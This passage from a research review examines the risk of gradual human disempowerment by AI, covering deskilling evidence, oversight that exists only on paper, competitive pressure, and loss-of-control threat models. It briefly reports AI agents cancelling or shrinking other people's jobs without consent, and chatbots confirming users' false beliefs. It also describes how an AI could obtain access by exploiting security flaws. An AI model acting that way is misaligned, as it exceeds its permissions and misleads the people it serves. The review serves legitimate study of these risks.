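The usual reply to this argument is that well-aligned AI would prevent a gradual loss of control. An AI system is "aligned" with someone if it reliably tries to do what that person wants. Owners and voters could learn from their aligned systems that they were losing influence, and get help defending it. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to an aligned and more capable AI might be a mistake.

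The author then asks how the people at the top would lose power in practice. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. These people would have strong reasons to agree on limits before they lost everything. Their situation would resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement but both do better if both keep it. Because the same sides meet repeatedly, each can punish a breach, so cooperation can last. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

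Kulveit and colleagues do not think alignment is enough to keep people in control, because much depends on whom the systems are aligned with. Companies and ministries will run many of the most important systems. A ministry with perfectly obedient AI would get better at whatever it already does, even if that includes ignoring citizens' complaints. Citizens with their own AI advisers would understand the problem better, but the advice would not give them a way to make the ministry change.

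The ten-to-one ratio is a personal guess, and even if the objection behind it is right, most people would have little power. Whether that is a loss of human control depends on who counts as "people". If a few hundred executives and officials still ran the world, humanity would not strictly have lost control, but nearly everyone else would have. Disaster researchers routinely study harm that some groups escape, so it is reasonable to apply the Pressure and Release model to this outcome, though that is an inference and Kulveit and colleagues do not describe it this way.

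Laws might also protect people who no longer had any economic value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers this with a mathematical argument about an AI that does not care about humans. Let *D* be how much the AI depends on people, *C* what a conflict would cost it, and *s* the share of resources that people need. Institutions that rest on mutual advantage protect people only while

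*D* + *C* > *s*.

The figures in this example are invented, and all are percentages of total resources. If *D* is 8, *C* is 5 and *s* is 10, *D* + *C* is 13, which is more than *s*, so the AI does better by keeping to the arrangement. If *D* falls to 1, *D* + *C* is only 6, and the AI gains by breaking it. Economic growth would not solve this, since a richer AI still has no reason to give people what they need and can outbid them for land, energy and materials.

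The paper accepts that laws would work if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. Much of the disagreement is about whether such laws are possible. The paper also assumes that the AI has its own interests and no concern for people, which is a stronger assumption than Kulveit and colleagues make.

### Culture

For most of history, a culture that made its members unable to feed themselves or raise children tended to disappear. Once AI did the productive work, this check would weaken, because a society could adopt beliefs that were bad for people without becoming less productive. AI systems would also make more of the stories, news and conversation that people take in. Companies might train these systems to hold people's attention, which could change what people want over time.

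*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the historical point convincing but doubts the conclusion, because people would still choose what to watch and read, and if they kept their wealth, producers would have to please them. People who became addicted to certain content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the habits of those who were flourishing. But this defence works slowly, and it may fail if the content changes what people regard as flourishing. It also relies on people keeping their wealth, so it is weaker if the economic argument is right.

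Some early evidence suggests that machines can enter close relationships quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues with children and robots at home. The robots could not speak, but they were built for warmth and touch. Within days the children had formed strong bonds with them, and the robots provided a sense of security while the mothers were away. This makes it plausible that robots could influence children's upbringing. It is little evidence of whether those children would grow up to accept rule by AI, and Jedlička thinks some people would react against machines that limited their freedom.

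### Whether people would see it coming and stop it

By definition, a gradual process leaves time to act. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* uses this against premise 6 and suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to see, when researchers would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. It adds that moderate misalignment may not last. If AI systems were aligned well enough to do honest research, millions of them could work on improving alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage that research, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power.

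The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that give their owners a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of the value to worthless ends. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI deserves to replace humanity. Customers dislike warnings, so companies stop selling AI that gives them.

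In this story, leaders see the danger and still fail to agree. Each country would want to inspect the training data and code of the other's AI to check that it would keep a promise. But the inspecting AI might pass secrets home, so neither country allows the inspection. Agreement is even harder for democracies, where hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to act together.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls gradual loss of control a coherent threat, more convincing than the author expected but still unlikely. The author doubts that culture would change so much among people who live very long lives, and expects power to be concentrated enough for leaders to strike a deal. The scenario still shows that "someone would notice" is not a complete answer to premise 6. Responding later would also require working institutions, which the earlier premises predict people would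 be losing.

### Accumulative risk and polycrisis

Two other accounts of gradual catastrophe start with harm that AI causes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system suddenly does something disastrous, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

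Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause already unstable markets to crash, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are busy with their own crises, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

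Civilisations have collapsed before without destroying humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, because economies and supply chains mostly recovered.

Bales calls a similar idea a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse, and divides it into three claims:

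- **HARMS:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality.
- **INTERACTION:** these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** the combined harm will cause or amount to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The model also depends on assumptions that Bales states but does not defend. Bales assumes that no single actor will decisively dominate the world in the coming decades, and that change will be slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools. Bales also assumes that AI agents will not have the boundless goals of the imaginary machine that turns the whole world into paperclips, and that AI will quickly become more capable and spread through the economy, the military and research. These assumptions describe only the start of the process, so it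 can still end with one group holding nearly all the power.

Most of the support for INTERACTION comes from the idea that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others, which disaster studies calls its capacity. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions. Covid-19, for example, left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the effects, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

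From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a takeover by AI systems, and "systemic control loss", in which groups hand decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. This last route is close to gradual disempowerment, and Bales cites Kulveit and colleagues in describing it. A takeover would be easier in this setting because AI systems would already hold much of the power and society would be less able to resist.

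Bales wanted to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately left out the benefits of AI and the ways one harm might reduce another, such as a serious accident leading to stricter regulation. The argument therefore can't be used to estimate how likely the outcome is. Bales finished the paper in February 2025, and its description of language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary now understates them.

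The three accounts overlap, but they disagree about what goes wrong and what the end looks like.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Institutions stop needing people | Disruptions weaken society's ability to recover | Harms make one another worse |
| Final trigger | Not needed | Needed | Possible, but not needed |
| End state | People permanently lose influence | Civilisation collapses for good | Humanity loses its long-term potential, by one of several routes |
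| Could society look orderly at the end? | Yes | No | Yes, on some routes |

If AI systems made every important decision in a rich, peaceful country and the citizens could no longer change those decisions, Kulveit and colleagues would say that the citizens had been disempowered. On Kasirzadeh's account, no catastrophe would have happened, because nothing had collapsed. Bales would ask whether the situation was permanent and whether it ruled out a much better future.

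These differences are easy to blur. Chin's definition of gradual loss of control closely matches Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but Chin illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment. Evidence that society is becoming fragile would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis but lend little support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which applies even to a stable society. Anyone tracing the causes therefore has to choose which outcome to explain. The outcome explained here is the loss of influence, with or without a collapse.

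### The objection that society would fight back

In August 2026, Jedlička criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as too passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that their accounts include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but almost none that slows things down. This mainly challenges premises 4 and 5. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise, and that the expectation of powerful AI may provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and says it could come before any technical breakthrough.

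People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI companies, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

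Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Countries have different laws and institutions. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, which may help it absorb the loss of jobs, while the Communist Party of China can control how companies use AI. Because of these differences, AI would spread faster in some countries than in others, and some might turn back.

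This is a fair criticism of any account that presents one smooth path for the whole world. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain it, but Jedlička finds their treatment too brief. The historical examples support the critique less than they first appear to. The machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect, by Jedlička's own account, and factories kept their machines. Strikes hurt employers because employers need the strikers. If premise 2 is right, workers would lose that leverage as AI took over their jobs, so resistance would have its best chance early on, before most people had felt the loss.

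A country that restricted AI might preserve its citizens' influence, but Bales expects groups that hold back to lose out to those that don't. The argument depends heavily on how strong this competitive pressure is, which neither paper measures. Bales also suggests that conflict could speed up the loss of control, because unrest weakens the governments that would have to control AI.

Jedlička concedes several of these points. A failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often corrected themselves, but people who study only the ones that survived may overestimate how reliably this happens. The future could also follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. Still, the critique establishes that an account of gradual disempowerment has to explain why resistance fails in each country, rather than assume that it does.

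## Unsafe conditions created by dependence on AI

An unsafe condition in AI can be defined as a present, observable state in which people could not notice, contest or reverse what an automated system does. This definition is inferred from the Pressure and Release model. The condition lies in the people and institutions around the system, so it can exist even when the system works perfectly. For example, a hospital might rely for years on software that never misjudges an urgent case, even though nobody on the staff could tell if it started making mistakes.

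Most reliance on tools is harmless by this definition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) gives the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. It argues that a lost skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. A driver whose GPS fails will usually notice within minutes and can follow road signs or ask for directions.

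Four unsafe conditions are especially relevant to AI. The tests in this table are inferences from the definition.

| Unsafe condition | What would count as evidence | Ordinary reliance on a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | People work worse without AI than they did before they had it, or than similar people who never had it, and they need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes | The lost skill plays no part in checking the tool |
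| No working fallback | Essential work stops when the system is off | Work slows down, or can wait |
| Oversight that exists only on paper | Reviewers approve errors that someone planted to test them, or have no power to refuse | Nobody checks every result, but independent tests show how often the tool is wrong, and someone acts on them |
| Reliance on a few suppliers | One supplier's failure disrupts many organisations, and they can't switch in time | Customers can easily change supplier |

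### Lost skills

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was used. They compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

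The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop, but other factors might. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which made room for more people from the waiting list, and the clinics' caseload nearly doubled. The clinics that had found the most adenomas before also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. They may have been searching less carefully even with the AI's help, but a change in the patients could also explain this.

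Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate hardly changed (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate after removal was 36.3%, but it was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

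The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss fades once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a clinic that has given up AI, but not one that uses it every week and has an occasional outage. The final phase of their study also had little data, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival research groups.

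Some critics accept that doctors' skills may change but doubt that this is necessarily harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued that doctors who no longer have to scan every frame may use the freed attention to examine more of the bowel. They called this "skill reallocation" and argued that it becomes unsafe only when institutions do not preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

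Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, though on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) asked 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without help. The people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them. This gap may overstate the effect, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test by using AI. A second experiment, with 667 people, used a pretest instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71% compared with 77%.

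How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who received "metacognitive" feedback, meant to help them decide what to hand over to the AI, later performed about as well without the AI as people who had never had it.

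Such losses are easy to miss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone. A manager who sees only assisted work would therefore overestimate what people can do without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. A firm that judged its juniors by their assisted drafts could promote people who had not learned the work.

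An overseer also needs to recognise when a system has failed and decide what to do next, which takes different skills from doing the task well. Aviation has the longest record on this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2014 in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose failures. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study of pilots in which manual skills suffered too. Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the fraction experiments tested whether people could catch a faulty AI, so both provide only indirect evidence of an unsafe condition.

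### No working fallback

A fallback for an AI system might be staff who can do the work by hand, an older system or a second AI model. A written plan is weak evidence that the fallback works. An organisation learns more from switching the AI system off for a day, or from an outage.

At one large company, an AI assistant raised the number of issues that 5,172 customer-support agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of that gain during outages. This was ordinary reliance, because the agents could continue working without the assistant and were still better at the work than before they had it.

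In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and interviews to study office workers during four days without language models, and found gaps in their work that normal use had hidden. These gaps show how far the technology has spread, but for office workers the result is usually only an inconvenience, such as a late report. Dependence would be unsafe if an ambulance service could not dispatch vehicles without its AI system.

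Staff cuts can remove a fallback for much longer than an outage. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a process that begins when AI produces work that looks good. Managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, a mistake Rohde calls "capability masking". They hire fewer people and rely more on outside platforms. Experienced staff then leave with knowledge that nobody wrote down, and there are too few junior posts to train their successors. Rohde calls this "capability erosion". The firm may produce as much as before but be unable to recover when something breaks.

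Rohde's paper combines existing research and has no new data. Rohde mentions that Microsoft cut about 3% of its workforce in May 2025 and that Amazon's chief executive expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce, but accepts that such examples don't prove that AI replaced the workers one for one. A direct test would compare how long firms take to recover from a failure before and after such cuts, but Rohde reports no such measurements.

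The evidence for masking is better. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Coding tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, though people may still misjudge how much the tools contribute. This improvement also weakens the part of Rohde's argument that relies on AI-written code needing a lot of human correction. But better tools could make erosion harder to notice, since a firm with fewer failures would have fewer chances to discover that nobody could fix them.

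### Oversight that exists only on paper

Many organisations ask a person to approve what an AI system recommends. Researchers can test whether this works by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the reviewer catches. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical studies of this kind. Doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors trained in how AI works. This tendency to defer to a machine when it is wrong is called automation bias. Sánchez treats the results only as signals, because they come from single studies or studies with weak designs.

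Reviewers may also be unable to see the problem from individual cases. Outside researchers tested a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed its poor performance. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily tell how often the model is wrong across thousands of patients, so approving individual alerts can't replace testing the whole system.

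But a human check is not always the safer choice. In a trial with 900 people who had diabetes, an AI system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Nobody claimed to oversee each decision, and the system's accuracy was measured independently, so this looks more like ordinary reliance than a safeguard that exists only on paper.

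A trial of diagnostic reasoning described by Sánchez shows why organisations may be tempted to drop human checks on AI or keep them only as a formality. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not benefit from advice that was often better than their own judgement. Doctors who ignore good advice and those who accept bad advice both have trouble telling the two apart. Riva and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. If that pattern holds for newer models, keeping meaningful human control will sometimes reduce accuracy.

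### Deference in everyday chatbot use

People can also let a chatbot make decisions that are formally still theirs. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and a third, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

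A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- reality distortion, in which the chatbot could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about surveillance
- value judgement distortion, in which someone asks the chatbot to decide what is right or wrong
- action distortion, in which someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to say to a partner

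One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard for such a short scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred, with users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. They found no clear cases involving value judgements. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

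The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

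In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of these people showed no regret. This suggests that people may not notice what a system is doing to them. But ratings were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that did not reflect their values.

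Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. The people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show what most people did afterwards. It also can't show what they would have done without AI, since someone who asks Claude whether to end a relationship might otherwise have asked a friend or an astrologer. And it can't measure a loss of collective influence, such as workers losing bargaining power. That loss could happen even if every chatbot gave excellent advice. The low rates of distortion, and the higher rates in personal conversations, are therefore weak evidence either for or against gradual disempowerment.

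### Reliance on a few suppliers

The Cloudflare outage showed that organisations can share a supplier without knowing it. An office that paid for two chatbots as a precaution would have had no backup if both depended on Cloudflare's network. An outage would be evidence of an unsafe condition only if it stopped essential work in many places at once and organisations could not switch to an alternative in time. A list of contracts is not enough to rule this out, because the service that fails may belong to a supplier's own supplier.

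Organisations that rely on the same AI model can also share its errors. About 60% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that model tended to confirm people's suspicions, a large share of users would have encountered that tendency in the same week. When many people ask different advisers, one adviser's mistake is more likely to stand out.

There is some evidence that shared models make people's work more alike. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more similar. In another experiment, rewarding originality made texts more diverse, but still less diverse than those people wrote alone. Similar short stories are harmless, but if many banks assessed risk in the same way, they might all miss the same danger.

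Rohde also expects firms that cut staff to depend more on outside platforms. A customer who has lost the skills to do the work, or even to judge a competing product, will find it hard to refuse new terms. Riva and colleagues suggest treating the ability to move knowledge from one system to another as a sign of an organisation's resilience. There is still much less evidence for this condition than there is on skills, because few of these studies observed an organisation trying to change supplier.

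### Choices about access and the "state of vulnerability"

These conditions concern people and institutions, while the "state of vulnerability" in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix and colleagues concerns an AI system with enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions.

In their account, people create this state largely through three kinds of choice. The first is the deployment context, which includes both the task and the setting. An army might use AI to transcribe old documents or to select targets, and only the second use is high-stakes. The second choice is which "affordances" to provide, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. The third is which permissions to grant. A system with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. A system with permission to run any code on a machine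 can act without the user knowing.

People may give an AI system too much access because they misunderstand the system, accept more risk in return for more usefulness, or want to keep up with competitors. Stix and colleagues also describe how an AI could obtain the access itself, for example by exploiting a security flaw. They recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, but expect people to become less strict about this as the benefits of wider access grow.

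The AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend, or it might fail in an unexpected way. As an example of an unexpected failure, the *Playbook* describes older language models that explained the word "distribute" when asked about a certain rare string of characters. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such faults in advance, so most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control.

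Much of that conclusion follows from the definition, which already assumes that the conditions are sufficient once a malfunction occurs. The harder question is whether society would let a system reach that position. The word "eventually" also depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a loss of control is 1% every year. Over 50 years, the total risk would be

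1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If the yearly risk started at 1% and better safeguards halved it each year, the total risk would stay below 2% indefinitely. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but they think testing, monitoring and emergency plans might keep a loss of control "suspended".

The Pressure and Release model connects this account with the unsafe conditions above. Permissions determine what a faulty system can do, while skills, fallbacks and oversight determine whether anyone could notice and stop it. Gradual disempowerment does not require a malfunction. If an AI system allocated a city's housing exactly as officials had asked, but residents could not contest its decisions and officials could no longer do without it, the city would already be in an unsafe condition. Extending the account to cases without a malfunction is an inference that goes beyond the scope Stix and colleagues chose.

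### Evidence that AI adds to people's capacity

Using AI can also make people more capable when they later work without it. Riva and colleagues looked specifically for evidence of this. In a randomised trial, 194 physics students learned more in less time with an AI tutor built on established teaching methods than in an interactive class. In another study, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. Students who asked it to explain ideas retained more than those who had it write for them.

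Among nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered later exam results by 17% compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints largely avoided the loss. These results suggest that AI use does not inevitably destroy skill, and that people are more likely to benefit when the AI is designed to teach. A company that wants work done quickly may have little reason to design it that way.

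At work, newcomers may have the most to gain. The assistant for customer-support agents had learned from the company's best performers and passed on knowledge that might otherwise have stayed with a few people. The least skilled agents improved by 30%. In Poland, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had used AI in their first training later performed better in independent colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it isn't conclusive, but it points in the opposite direction from the better-known Polish result.

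AI can improve a service while making it harder to provide without AI. A large Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. These are good reasons to use it, but if hospitals responded to the lighter workload by training fewer radiologists, they might not have enough people to read the scans during a long outage. They could lower that risk by keeping enough trained staff and having them regularly read scans with the AI off, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for colonoscopy.

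## Dynamic pressures from competition, automation and speed

A hospital whose radiologists have a lighter workload can still train as many of them as before. Whether it does depends partly on outside pressures, such as its budget, what other hospitals are doing and how soon better AI systems arrive. In the Pressure and Release model, these are dynamic pressures. Four seem especially relevant to dependence on AI: competition, the automation of work, the speed of technical progress, and debt. Rivalry between states and the ownership of computing power probably lie further back in the causal chain, as root causes. Placing the four pressures in the model is an inference, since *At Risk* is the only work cited below that uses it.

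### Competition between firms

Competition could make firms dependent on AI. One firm hands a decision, such as setting prices, to an AI system and wins customers because it reacts faster. Its rivals lose business until they do the same. Once they have all done so, no firm has an advantage, but each has lost some of its ability to make the decision itself.

Suppose two firms share yearly profits of 12, and each chooses whether to hand the decision over to an AI system. If both make the same choice, each gets 6. If only one hands over the decision, it gets 10 and its rival gets 2. Handing over also costs a firm 2, because it loses staff who could have caught the system's mistakes. The figures in this table are invented, and Firm A's result comes first in each cell.

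| | Firm B keeps the decision | Firm B hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the decision** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Firm A hands it over** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Firm B keeps the decision, Firm A gets 8 by handing it over and 6 by keeping it. If Firm B hands it over, Firm A gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by keeping it. Whatever its rival does, Firm A does better by handing the decision over, and the same is true for Firm B. Both therefore hand it over and get 4 each, instead of the 6 they had before.

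The result depends on two quantities. Let *a* be the profit a firm takes from its rival by being the only one to hand over (here 4), and *c* the net cost of handing over (here 2). The firms are trapped only if

*a* > *c* > 0.

If customers hardly cared about speed and *a* was 1, both firms would keep the decision. A fine of 3 for handing it over would have the same effect, since it would raise *c* to 5. Firms that compete year after year may also hold back for fear of retaliation. With these figures, that fear is enough if each year there is at least a 50% chance that the competition will continue for another year. But each firm has to be able to see what the other is doing, and a manager's signature on an automated decision would hide the automation. An explicit agreement to hold back might also break competition law.

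The table also stops applying if AI is better for both firms. If it cut each firm's costs by 3, *c* would be −1 and both would end up with 7, so neither would want to give it up. Any harm would fall on employees or customers, who do not appear in the table. This case may matter more for gradual disempowerment, which can happen without firms regretting that they adopted AI.

There is little direct evidence of how often real firms face such a trap. Rohde describes steady peer pressure to automate, and mentions that Salesforce, a software company, said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. This shows that a firm changed its plans, but not that a competitor forced it to. A better test would be whether firms with many close rivals hand decisions to AI sooner than similar firms with few. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan,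 2026) mentions regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback as forces that slow adoption.

### When everyone has their own AI agent

Competing people may increasingly send AI agents to act for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when those agents have to share something. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings to compare one agent serving everybody, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested, when team members could message each other.

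| Setting | What people shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | An overnight budget for AI jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software project | Time to test code changes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
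| Personal assistants | A group food order or booking | One person's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | |

The team in the research group achieved only 7% of the best possible value when it could not send messages. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

The agents mostly failed in ways other than grabbing resources for their own users. In the research setting, many did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, and group scores were usually higher in the episodes where they did. Neither result follows from the payoff table. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had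 nearly always been sent the request, but often committed before the message reached its working context.

Some of the fixes were simple. Clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the clinic team's success rate from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. In the software project, telling agents the release manager's order of priorities raised the team's result from 81% to about 97%, above the coordinator's 92%. Adding a team lead helped the research group. When checkout was blocked until an agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues simply reran them.

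The experiments cover AI agents sharing budgets and calendars, and provide little evidence about firms competing for customers. Language models helped write every scenario, and the researchers did not check the AI judges of consent and fabrication against human judgements. Still, one can infer another possible route to dependence from the results. If separate agents keep interfering with each other, an obvious remedy is to let one system decide for everyone, and a clinic or office that does so relies more heavily on that system. The simpler fixes also worked, so this remedy isn't always necessary.

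### Automation and the supply of trained people

Automation could reduce the number of people able to oversee AI even if no one is laid off. AI first takes over the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners. Firms then hire fewer beginners, and students who notice this choose other subjects. Some years later there are fewer experienced people to hire, so firms depend more on AI. Rohde argues that firms can take the early steps without acting in bad faith. Labour is one of the most visible costs in a company's accounts, so a hiring freeze improves the figures quickly, while the loss of future experts takes years to show.

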